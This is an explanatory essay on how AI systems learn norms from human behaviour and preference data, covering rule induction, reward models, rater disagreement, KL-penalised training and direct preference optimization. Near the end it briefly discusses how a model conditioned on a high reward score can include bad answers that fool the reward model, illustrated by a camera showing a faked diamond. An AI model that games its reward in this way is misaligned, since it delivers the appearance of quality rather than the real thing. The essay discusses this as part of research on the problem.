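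None of this makes the theory less useful to developers. The 2024 version recalls an old worry about how to get a cleaning robot to throw away sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones. A language model trained on human writing already has the information that phones are more likely than wrappers to belong to someone, so developers can tell it to behave as a human cleaner would. The paper also argues against seeking one set of values for every system, since a comedy-writing assistant and a customer-service assistant should behave differently. It acknowledges that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour.

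### Inferring the rule

A machine could treat rules as hypotheses and work out which best explains what people do and say. It would then calculate a credence that an obligation exists, rather than the probability of an act or a rating.

Suppose a newcomer to a town watches five people in the park. Beforehand, she thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the park has a rule against walking on the grass. If there is a rule, she thinks each passer-by has a 0.9 probability of walking round the grass, and anyone who crosses it has a 0.4 probability of being told off by a bystander. If there is no rule, she thinks these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01.

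| What she sees | Probability if there is a rule | Probability if there is no rule | Odds of a rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people walk round | 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 | 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.063 | 10.5 to 1 |
| The fifth walks across | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.1 to 1 |
| A bystander tells him off | 0.4 | 0.01 | 84 to 1 |

She should be almost 99% sure that there is a rule. Without the telling-off, she would be only about 56% sure. The breach and the telling-off together multiply the odds by 8, while each person who walks round multiplies them by 1.8. She therefore learns more from the one person who broke the rule than from any one person who kept it. An imitator trained on the same five people would walk across the grass a fifth of the time.

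The philosopher Shaun Nichols thinks that children learn moral rules in roughly this way. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, applies to this learning what statisticians call the size principle, by which the narrower of two hypotheses that fit the evidence is more probable. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates the principle with dice. A friend picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it 12 times, and every result is below 6. A ten-sided die could have done this, but the results are (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as probable with a six-sided one, which covers fewer possibilities.

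In the same way, a child might wonder whether she must only avoid dropping litter or must also pick up litter that other people drop. If the wider rule were in force, her parents would presumably sometimes tell her off for walking past litter. Suppose half of their complaints would be about that. Five complaints, all about dropping litter, would then support the narrower rule 2⁵, or 32, times as strongly as the wider one. Nichols, in *Rational rules*, uses this reasoning to explain why people usually think a rule forbids causing harm but not allowing it. This tendency can change. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* reports that people who had read about laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

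Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built software agents that learn rules by watching other agents. The agents live in a simulated world where they eat apples and where a river gets dirty unless somebody cleans it. Three experienced agents followed five rules, such as a prohibition on taking apples from another agent's land and a duty for farmers to pay cleaners. A fourth agent had to identify these rules from a list of 68 candidates by watching the other three. It assumed that they were pursuing their own interests within whatever rules there were, so when an agent passed up apples on somebody else's land, the learner took this as evidence of a prohibition.

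The agent learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn only from rewards need millions. It obeyed a rule once its credence in that rule was high enough. This resembles the threshold rule, except that the threshold applies to the probability that a duty exists rather than the probability that anyone fulfils it. An agent that was sure of a rule could therefore keep obeying it even if it saw others break it.

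The agent's average confidence that farmers had to pay cleaners reached only 0.4, apparently because farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them and often failed, which the agent took as evidence against the duty. It also learned many rules that nobody was following. By the end it was at least 95% sure of 83% of the five real rules, but only 32% of the rules it was that sure of were real. (Some of the extra rules followed logically from real ones, so the 32% figure understates its accuracy.) For instance, it concluded that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty. The river rarely got that dirty because the cleaners were doing their job, so this is another case of the oboe problem, where something that doesn't happen looks forbidden.

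Sanctions would probably have prevented some of these errors, but the experiments didn't include any. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that a sanction is evidence that a rule exists and also gives a motive to obey it. The list of 68 candidate rules made the agent's task easier, because the agent didn't have to consider the endlessly many other rules that fit the same behaviour.

### Three mill owners

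Learning from people is most likely to go wrong when most of them are mistaken. Suppose 97 of the 100 mill owners in a town in 1820 employ small children. The other three refuse because they correctly believe it is wrong.

A machine that imitates the owners will employ children 97% of the time. Inverse reinforcement learning doesn't help, because a refusal could mean that an owner cares about children or that he is bad at making money. If the machine assumes that all the owners are noisily rational and want the same thing, it will treat the three refusals as noise.

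A machine that predicts judgments does no better. If the 97 owners rate child labour 8 out of 9 for appropriateness and the other three rate it 0, the average is 7.76. A machine that answered 7.76 would be perfectly accurate, and the three would have lowered its answer by only about a quarter of a point. If we scored each owner by their distance from the average, as Strimling and colleagues scored their participants, the three would also get the worst scores. Scoring this way is harmless when the question is what most people think, but it would be a serious mistake to interpret the score as moral competence.

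The theory of appropriateness can at least describe how the three might change the norm. A single person who departs from a convention sets only a weak precedent, so change usually requires people to act together. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a whole group adopted a minority's convention once the minority made up about 25% of it. They deny that appropriateness is inherently conservative, but on their definition, refusing to employ children becomes normative only when enough people approve of it. The theory gives no basis for saying that the three were right before then.

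A machine that infers rules would correctly conclude that the town has no rule against child labour. It would go wrong if it then concluded that child labour is permissible. People seem to make a similar inference. Ayars and Nichols (2020), in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people treat consensus as evidence that a moral claim is true for everyone. Even people who thought a moral claim was true only relative to a group regarded highly unusual views as mistaken. But the mill owners' agreement, like the slaveholders', is weak evidence because each group profits from the practice it accepts.

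May makes a related objection to Nichols. The evidence in Nichols's account is mostly what parents or society treat as a violation, which May says isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics. According to Levine et al. (2024), people sometimes go beyond such evidence when deciding whether somebody may break a rule, by imagining what those affected would agree to if they could negotiate. A machine could do this without counting how many people break the rule. It would still have to decide who takes part in the imagined negotiation, and the mill owners might have left the children out.

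May's example is the rapid change in American attitudes to gay people, which he argues went well beyond correcting a "sampling error". Many people already loved a child or a friend who then came out, and they found that they couldn't consistently respect that person's relationship and condemn others like it. A mill owner who would never send his own daughter into the mill is similarly inconsistent. A machine trained on his letters and accounts could learn to predict how he treats both his daughter and his workers' children, and the inconsistency wouldn't make its predictions less accurate. To reach the same conclusion as the three, the machine would have to treat the inconsistency as a reason for him to change.

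## What does a reward model's score measure?

Developers can show human raters two of a machine's outputs and ask which is better, instead of inferring norms from what people do or say. They use the raters' choices, called preference data, to train a reward model, which gives any output a score. A language model can then learn to produce outputs that score highly.

### From a choice to a score

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how to get her father, who has dementia, to take his pills. One answer suggests hiding them in jam. Another suggests asking his doctor whether the medicine comes in a different form. A rater reads both and picks the one she thinks is better.

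Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe how developers usually turn such choices into scores. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log odds of choosing one answer over another equal the difference between their scores:

ln [P(jam) / P(doctor)] = score(jam) − score(doctor),

where P(jam) is the probability that a rater chooses the jam answer over the doctor answer. This is the formula for noisily rational drivers with β set to 1, except that it now describes people judging answers.

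Developers train the reward model with the same penalty as the system that imitated drivers. If 70 of 100 raters choose the jam answer, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives that choice a probability of 0.7. The two scores then differ by ln(70/30), or about 0.85.

So a reward model also learns a frequency, but it learns how often people make a certain judgment about an act rather than how often they do it. The 70 raters could all have made their judgment without ever having hidden a pill in jam.

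Whitfill and Slocum (2025) note in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair of answers. The reward model therefore has to estimate the 0.7 from choices between other answers that it treats as similar.

### Three ways to get 70 out of 100

At least three quite different groups of raters could produce the same gap of 0.85.

- All 100 raters find the jam answer slightly more useful. They aren't sure, and each would choose it seven times in ten.
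- Seventy raters slightly prefer the jam answer, and the other 30 think it is gravely wrong to deceive a sick man about his medicine.
- Forty raters read both answers and choose the jam. The other 60 are tired and click at random, and 30 of them happen to click on each answer.

A developer who cares about obligations would want to respond to these groups differently, because the 30 objectors may have noticed a duty that the majority overlooked, whereas the 60 tired raters haven't noticed anything. But the formula uses only the 70–30 split. Halpern and colleagues report more generally that one comparison per rater can't distinguish people who are all indifferent from people evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per rater can be enough, under some assumptions about how their preferences are structured.

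The evidence suggests that most disagreement between raters isn't noise, though the standard method treats it as such. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two datasets where several people rated each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In a sample of these cases, most of the disagreement came from differences of taste or from requests that could be read in more than one way. The most common cause was how long an answer should be. Some raters also disagreed about whether the chatbot should have refused to answer. Reward models trained on these data gave the two answers scores that were about as far apart when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

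Some of the disagreement is noise, however, and that noise can affect answers to moral questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that removing only the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment about harm for nearly one prompt in five.

The score also doesn't measure how much is at stake. Whitfill and Slocum compare two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives accurate health advice and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly everybody would choose the better answer in both pairs, so the score gaps would be about the same. If one version of a chatbot corrects the dangerous advice and another corrects the spelling in two answers, the second version is ahead two to one when we count wins.

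The man who had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing his crossword had the same problem, because probabilities didn't measure which mattered more. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only choices between answers can always find the best available model. They suggest asking raters how much they would pay for each improvement, and they collected more than 25,000 of these valuations. For example, raters would pay 6.34 to replace an error message with a list of data structures, but only 0.13 for a more formal definition of "nuclear family". The raters reported that giving a figure made each judgment take only 6–10% longer.

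Willingness to pay is an odd measure of duty, since people might pay more to improve their own recipes than to protect a stranger from bad advice. A simpler method is to ask people whether their preference is strong or weak. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) reports that many datasets already record this. The answers would distinguish the 30 objectors from people with a mild preference, but not from people who strongly dislike jam.

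Other considerations don't show up in any single choice. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) points out that the data show that one answer is better, but not why. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, add that some priorities, such as equal treatment, depend on what happens in other cases. A rater who sees two replies to one loan applicant can't tell whether either treats the applicant as the bank treats everyone else.

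### A scale without a zero

If we add 1,000 to every score, the gaps between scores stay the same, and so do the predicted choices. Scores of 2 and 1.15 fit the 70 raters as well as −8 and −8.85 do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the zero point is arbitrary for each prompt separately, so we can't assume that a score of 3 for a recipe is better than a score of 1 for a piece of legal advice.

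Permission needs a line between permitted and forbidden acts, but a comparison can only show which of two acts people prefer. In deontic logic, two incompatible acts can both be permitted or both be forbidden. Suppose a man asks for a letter threatening his former wife, and 70 of 100 raters choose the milder of two drafts. Another man asks for a birthday poem, and 70 of 100 raters choose the funnier of two drafts. The gap in score is 0.85 in both cases, but the chatbot may send either poem and shouldn't send either letter.

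Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give the score a zero point by letting raters reject every answer. They define an answer's score as the log odds that a rater chooses it rather than rejecting all the answers. In the table, three groups of 100 raters each see two answers, A and B.

| | Choose A | Choose B | Reject both | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday poems | 63 | 27 | 10 | 1.84 | 0.99 |
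| Advice about the pills | 49 | 21 | 30 | 0.49 | −0.36 |
| Threatening letters | 7 | 3 | 90 | −2.55 | −3.40 |

The gap between A and B is 0.85 in every row, but now we can also tell from the scores that most raters would accept neither letter. In Rho and Lee's experiments, a system that answered only when an answer scored high enough gave 70% fewer unacceptable answers than a system that always gave its highest-scoring answer.

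This zero marks what raters will tolerate, which isn't quite the same as what is permitted. A rater may reject a poem merely for being dull, and Rho and Lee expect people to be stricter about factual questions than about creative ones. The zero is still closer to marking what is permitted than anything in the usual data.

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed Malaysian participants three answers to each of 107 questions and asked whether each answer was acceptable, instead of asking them to compare the answers. Three people judged each answer, and for 85 of the questions, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority of them. They give the example of the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. A method that keeps only the most popular answer treats the other as a failure.

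Of the 107 questions, 85 (79%) had two or more acceptable answers. Participants accepted 65% of the answers overall, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, the share would have been about the same, at 80%. So the study shows that people often accept more than one answer when they aren't made to choose, but the count alone doesn't show that they agreed on which ones.

### Adding up people who disagree

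When raters disagree, a reward model has to combine their choices into one score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to choices affected by "hidden context" ranks answers by their Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the data the model receives, such as who the rater is or what instructions she had.

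Jean-Charles de Borda was an eighteenth-century Frenchman who proposed a voting rule in which candidates score a point from each voter for every rival they beat. Here, the Borda count of an answer is the average probability that a rater chooses it over another answer. The proof relies on a property of the best fit. If the model predicted that an answer would win less often than it does, raising its score would reduce the penalty. So at the best fit, for every answer,

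average predicted chance of winning = average actual chance of winning.

The right-hand side is the Borda count. The left-hand side goes up when the answer's score goes up, so the answers with the highest Borda counts must have the highest scores. (The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random, and a model that can give each answer any score.)

With only two answers, this amounts to a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from poorer families. Suppose 80 of 100 users each lose one point of value by reading about it, and the other 20 each gain ten. Mentioning the grant then does 200 points of good and 80 of harm. But 80 users choose the answer that leaves it out, so that answer scores higher by ln(80/20),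 about 1.39. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from choices alone, however many choices it has.

With more than two answers, the result depends on which answers are compared. Suppose developers add two clumsier versions of the doctor answer. Every rater prefers the original to both, and the raters are evenly split between the two. The jam answer still wins 70% of the time against each version of the doctor answer, so its Borda count is 0.70. The original doctor answer wins 30% of the time against the jam answer and always beats the clumsier versions, so its count is (0.3 + 1 + 1) / 3, or about 0.77. Before the clumsier versions were added, the jam answer scored 0.85 more than the doctor answer. Now the best-fitting scores put the original doctor answer about 0.27 ahead, although no rater has changed her mind and most raters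 still prefer the jam answer to each of the others.

Language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen by accident. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that resemble others, though someone has to decide which answers count as similar.

The hidden context can also be the norm that a rater was applying. Anthropic published a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful of two answers and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on both together. They tested the models on prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

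| Choices used in training | Harmful answer scored higher | Agreed with raters about which answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more helpful? | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Which is less harmful? | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model applies neither standard. It puts helpfulness and danger into the same number, so a dangerous answer can make up for the danger by being helpful enough. Deontic logicians give each of two codes its own operator, and developers could likewise keep two scores, but only if they know which question each rater was answering.

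Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that the reward model instead estimate a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that raters judged by different standards. When they ranked answers by the bottom of each range, one version of the method scored the harmful answer higher only 13.4% of the time. It agreed with raters about helpfulness 66.2% of the time, slightly less often than the ordinary combined model. Zhang and colleagues later used ranges of scores to identify pairs of answers that raters disagreed about.

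Researchers have since studied reward learning as a kind of election. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences implicitly contains a rule for making collective decisions. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple reward model, which calculates scores from a fixed list of features, can rank an answer above one that every rater prefers. They also describe Nash learning, which uses no scores and instead trains a model to produce a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a majority vote.

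A better voting rule would represent the raters more faithfully, but the 97 mill owners who employed small children would still win under any of these rules.

### Is the dog aggressive, or does it break the rules?

Raters' answers also depend on what the developers ask them. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that people asked about the relevant facts give different answers from people asked whether something breaks a rule. A machine that learns to recognise those facts and then applies the rule to them may therefore judge differently from people asked about the rule directly.

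They invented four rules, each with three conditions. An item broke the rule if it met any one of them.

| Items | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Photographs of clothes, for an office or school | Shows a lot of skin; has text or pictures on it; includes short shorts or a short skirt |
| Photographs of meals, for a school | High in sugar; contains a lot of fried food; has less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables |
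| Photographs of dogs, for a block of flats | Large; not well groomed; looks aggressive |
| Comments, for an online forum | Negative about race, religion or similar characteristics; threatening; obscene |

The study used 2,000 items of each type and had 3,373 participants in the United States and Canada. In the descriptive condition, participants saw a dog and said whether it was large, whether it was badly groomed and whether it looked aggressive. They weren't told about a rule, but the researchers counted the dog as a violation if a participant said yes to any of these. In the normative condition, other participants read the rule, said whether the dog broke it and then marked which of the three features it had. Twenty people judged each item in each condition.

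People who answered only the factual questions found more violations than people who also judged whether an item broke a rule, which suggests that judging a rule involves more than finding the facts and applying the rule to them. The average difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and less than 8 points for clothes and comments. For 11 of the 12 conditions, participants were less likely to say that an item met the condition if they were also judging whether it broke a rule.

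The share of items on which the two groups differed significantly ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. It was 63% for the meals that people found hard to agree on.

Balagopalan and colleagues tested several explanations. One was that "a lot of skin" might mean something different for an office than for a party, and only people who had read the rule knew that the clothes were for an office. So they told another group where the clothes, meals, dogs or comments were supposed to belong before asking the factual questions. This group's answers still differed from those of people judging the rule. It also made no significant difference whether participants gave their verdict before or after answering the factual questions, or whether they were asked about breaking the rule or complying with it.

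The researchers suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt when they were judging a rule. A mistake about whether a dog looks aggressive is only a mistake, but a mistaken verdict might cost someone their pet. Suppose a participant thinks that wrongly finding a violation is twice as bad as wrongly missing one. If p is her credence that the dog is aggressive, she should find a violation only if

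p × 1 > (1 − p) × 2,

which means that p must be greater than 2/3. When she is 60% sure, she could sensibly answer "yes" to "Does it look aggressive?" and "no" to "Does it break the rule?"

The researchers then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested how well they predicted the verdicts of people who had judged the rule. Models trained on the factual labels were less accurate and found violations too often in all four settings. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding errors to 20% to 40% of the training labels, or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For the forum comments, using a larger model raised accuracy by about 2%, while training the small model on labels from people who had judged the rule raised it by about 5.5%.

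The models were tested against the verdicts of people who had judged whether each item broke a rule, so models trained on different labels were bound to do worse. The experiment shows how much worse. Balagopalan and colleagues admit that it is an open question which way of judging is correct. They also deliberately chose items that could arguably meet a condition, so the difference would probably be smaller for ordinary items. Participants did not judge whether the rule itself was a good one.

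Even so, this is strong evidence that developers can't get normative judgments by collecting factual ones and applying the rule afterwards. A landlord who used the factual model would turn away dogs that most people would let in after reading his rule.

### The is–ought objection

Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that learning from preferences runs into Hume's problem at the outset. Preference data record which output somebody clicked on. That person may have been expressing a deep moral commitment or a whim, going along with other people, misunderstanding the question, or trying to influence how the system will behave later. The record is the same in each case, and collecting more records doesn't help. A reward model therefore learns what people prefer, which may not be what they ought to prefer.

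In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They think people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a preference is a poor substitute for the reasons behind it. They also observe that expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. In their view, developers often mistake a judgment based on one norm, such as whether an answer is harmless, for a preference that takes everything into account.

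The two papers recommend different remedies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow normative standards that suit their roles, such as the standard of a good assistant, and want the people affected to agree on those standards. Spizzirri thinks any standard will fail once it stops changing, partly because AI systems will alter the world it was written for.

Defenders of preference learning can reply that they never meant to derive an "ought" from clicks alone. They can add a premise:

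1. Of 100 trained raters, 92 judged that the doctor answer was better by the published guidelines.
2. A chatbot ought to give the answer that most trained raters judge to be better by the published guidelines.
3. So the chatbot ought to give the doctor answer.

This argument is valid. It has the form that Hume's complaint requires, with an "ought" in the premises as well as in the conclusion.

Spizzirri considers a version of this reply, in which developers assume that people have a utility function and use data only to estimate it. He answers that this moves the gap without closing it, because the assumption is "a normative commitment disguised as a modeling choice". He is right that the second premise is normative and that no amount of preference data could establish it. But the premise isn't disguised if developers state it openly, and people can then argue about it by asking who wrote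 the guidelines, whom they leave out and whether they would lead to terrible answers in some cases. His criticism is fair when developers call the score "human values" and never state the premise.

He also objects that some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure, so no single scale could represent them. This is a better objection to Bradley–Terry scores, which make any two answers comparable. A rater who thinks that honesty favours one answer and kindness the other, and that neither matters more, still has to pick one. Flanigan and Si suggest letting people say they are undecided. They find that this could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn people's preferences accurately.

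### Is a rating just behaviour?

Another reply questions whether preference data are merely descriptive. It is a fact about a rater that she clicked on the doctor answer, but her click also expresses a verdict that this answer is better than the other by the standard she was given. Similarly, a judge who fines a driver is ruling that the driver broke the law. Alf Ross distinguished a legal norm from the statement that the norm is in force. We can likewise distinguish a rater's verdict, which is normative, from the record that she gave it, which is descriptive.

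The studies of raters support this reply. Participants in Balagopalan and colleagues' study gave different answers when they had a rule to apply, which would be hard to explain if their clicks were only habits. People's preferences also differ from what they do. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, trained three models to measure how closely an answer resembled what people write. The models could tell a person's answer from a chatbot's in almost every test, but they were poor at predicting which of two answers people would prefer. When the answers were of similar length, the models did no better than chance, and sometimes worse. If raters had been choosing what people usually write, the models should have predicted their choices well.

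So the frequency claim doesn't fit preference data as easily as it fits imitation learning. The 0.7 behind the jam answer's score is still a frequency, but it is the frequency of a verdict, which may be a good guide to what the standard requires. How good a guide it is depends on the raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they work under time pressure and may interpret the same instructions differently. They may also reward a confident answer that is wrong. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) says that a shared liking for familiar formats would also fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly.

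*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that OpenAI selected people to label data partly for their agreement with its own researchers. This is sensible if the aim is to apply OpenAI's standard consistently, just as a court would want judges who understand the law in the same way. But it makes agreement among the raters much weaker evidence that the standard is right.

The reward model predicts what raters would choose, as Holmes's lawyer predicts what a court will do, and doesn't apply the standard itself. A lawyer can correctly predict a wrongful conviction. Similarly, a reward model that reproduces the raters' mistakes has fitted its data well. To find those mistakes, someone has to judge the answers against the guidelines again.

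Even raters who follow their guidelines perfectly can be no better than those guidelines. If the 97 mill owners had written the guidelines, a conscientious rater would have marked down any answer that told an owner to send the children home.

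## What happens when a reward is turned back into a probability?

A reward model only scores answers. To get a chatbot that gives good answers, developers also have to change the probability that a language model produces each answer. They usually do this by reinforcement learning, using the score as the reward.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that a shop gave her £10 too much change, and asks what to do. The base model answers "Keep it" with probability 0.9 and "Give it back" with probability 0.1. Most raters think she ought to give it back, and the reward model scores that answer 2 points higher. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that difference into a prediction that about 88% of raters would choose "Give it back".

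### The KL penalty

If only the reward counted, the best model would output "Give it back" every time. That seems fine here, but the same model would also give everyone the same birthday poem, the one with the highest score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly and the poem was the best one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give another reason to keep a model near its starting point: the reward model is accurate only for the kind of text it was trained on.

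Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving away from the base model's probabilities. (In practice they often start from a model that has already learned from example answers, and its probabilities then take the place of the base model's.) KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, we take the logarithm of new probability / base probability for each answer, and average these logarithms using the new probabilities. Training then maximises

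average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β determines how much a departure costs. (For the noisily rational drivers, β multiplied the reward. Here the reward ends up divided by β, so a low β means that the reward counts for more.)

The table shows three possible models when β is 1, "Keep it" scores 0 and "Give it back" scores 2.

| How often the model says "Give it back" | Average reward | KL penalty | Total |
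|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no training) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 45% | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 |

By this measure, a model that always gives the good answer is worse than one that nobody has trained at all.

### Where training aims

Write π₀(y) for the base probability of an answer y, π(y) for its new probability and r(y) for its reward. At the best set of probabilities, moving a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. The gain from putting slightly more probability on y is

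r(y) − β ln [π(y) / π₀(y)] − β,

so this quantity must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in this way and describes the result as the base model "exponentially tilted" by the reward. Rafailov and colleagues show that no other set of probabilities does as well.

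When we compare two answers, Z cancels:

odds after training = odds before training × exp(reward gap / β).

The odds of "Give it back" start at 1 to 9. If β is 1, training multiplies them by e², or about 7.4, which makes them 0.82 to 1, a probability of about 45%. If β is 0.5, training multiplies them by e⁴, or about 55, and the probability is about 86%.

The base rate still counts, as we can see by varying it and keeping the reward gap at 2.

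| Base probability of the good answer | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 86% |
| 0.01 | 7% | 36% |

The raters' verdict is the same in every row. When the two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the chatbot gives the good answer exactly as often as raters would choose it. If the good answer starts out rare, the chatbot may still give the bad one most of the time.

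Rafailov and colleagues observe that developers might want a model to know about a misconception that half of people believe, but not to assert it in half of its answers. With a base probability of 0.5, a reward gap of 2 and β at 1, the model would still assert it 12% of the time.

Lowering β reduces the influence of the base rate. Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default, and at that value the target odds of "Give it back" would be about 54 million to 1. But a low β also magnifies small gaps in reward. When 70 of 100 raters preferred hiding a father's pills in jam to asking his doctor about them, the reward gap was only 0.85. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the odds of the jam answer become (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. So a chatbot that almost always gives the same advice may have learned from raters who disagreed about it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025)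 emphasise in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the shape of the target depends heavily on how strong the penalty is.

### Supposing that the answer is good

The formula for the odds has the same form as Bayes' theorem, which also multiplies prior odds by a factor for the evidence. Korbak and colleagues argue that training with a KL penalty *is* a Bayesian update, in which the base model supplies the prior and the evidence is the assumption that the output is good.

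They adapt this idea from control as inference, an approach to decision-making that treats choosing an action as working out what one probably did, given that it turned out well. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, traces it through earlier work by Todorov, Toussaint, Ziebart and Kappen. The method introduces a variable O that is 1 if an action is optimal and 0 if it isn't, and defines

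P(O = 1 | action) = exp(reward).

For this to be a probability, no reward can be above 0. We can arrange that in our example by subtracting 2 from both scores, which changes nothing else. "Give it back" then has a reward of 0 and counts as optimal with probability 1. "Keep it" has a reward of −2 and counts as optimal with probability e⁻², or about 0.135. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of "Give it back", given that the answer is optimal, is

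0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.135) ≈ 0.45,

as before. One could get the same result without any training by drawing answers from the base model, always accepting "Give it back", accepting "Keep it" 13.5% of the time, and drawing again after each rejection.

This is a probability of an act given an end, much like the one in Finlay's account of "ought". Finlay gave every option the same starting probability so that the bus wouldn't win merely because it was popular, and Levine does the same. Levine notes that this loses no generality, because one can always move unequal starting probabilities into the reward. If we do that here with β at 1, the KL penalty in effect gives "Keep it" a bonus of ln 9, or about 2.20 points, for being nine times as common. That slightly exceeds the 2 points by which raters prefer "Give it back", so the good answer ends up below 50%.

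A chatbot is therefore more likely to give an answer if it is common. This is often sensible, because the base model's probabilities also reflect its grammar and general knowledge, and most strings of words are nonsense.

The Bayesian reading explains why the penalty takes its form, and I find it convincing as mathematics, but it is less helpful in explaining the norm. Developers suppose that the answer is good, though nobody has observed this, and the reward defines what "good" means, just as the ideal condition *d* defined "everything required". Levine concedes that the definition of O might at first look "peculiar and arbitrary", but defends it because it leads to natural results.

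The choice of β is also hard to interpret as evidence. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 squares the factor that multiplies the odds, as though a second, independent group of raters had reached the same verdict. At 0.1, the same raters' verdict counts ten times. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers limited guidance on such settings. They also mention that raters in two well-known projects agreed only 68% and 72% of the time.

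Another difficulty is that we condition on a high score, and an answer can score highly without being good. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat language models as predictors that developers can steer by conditioning, and count training with a KL penalty as one way to do it. They warn that such a model can be conditioned only on what it could observe. If we condition on a camera showing a diamond in a vault, we include cases where a thief has taken the diamond and put a picture in front of the lens. Similarly, if we condition on a high score, we include bad answers that the reward model scores highly. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure that prediction is the best way to understand models trained on human feedback.

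Conditioning on success can also favour risky acts when luck affects the result. Suppose a safe act has a reward of −1, and a risky one has a reward of 0 or −10 with equal probability. The safe act is optimal with probability e⁻¹, or 0.37, and the risky one with probability 0.50. If both acts start out equally likely, conditioning on success raises the probability of the risky one to 58%, even though its average reward is −5. Levine explains that the calculation in effect assumes good luck, and he describes a modified method that doesn't. Finlay's formula went wrong in a similar way about the mine rescuers when the end was that all ten miners survive. The problem doesn't arise when a model is only writing an answer, because each word it chooses is the word that appears. It could arise when a model acts in the world.

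### Getting the score back from the probabilities

Since the formula turns rewards into probabilities, we can also use it to turn probabilities into rewards:

r(y) = β ln [π(y) / π₀(y)] + β ln Z.

In general nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, and Z is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The log odds that a rater chooses A over B are therefore

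β ln [π(A) / π₀(A)] − β ln [π(B) / π₀(B)].

This is the basis of direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. The method needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Developers adjust the language model's own probabilities until this formula predicts the raters' choices as well as possible. The training penalty is the same as for a reward model. Pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly influence each adjustment most.

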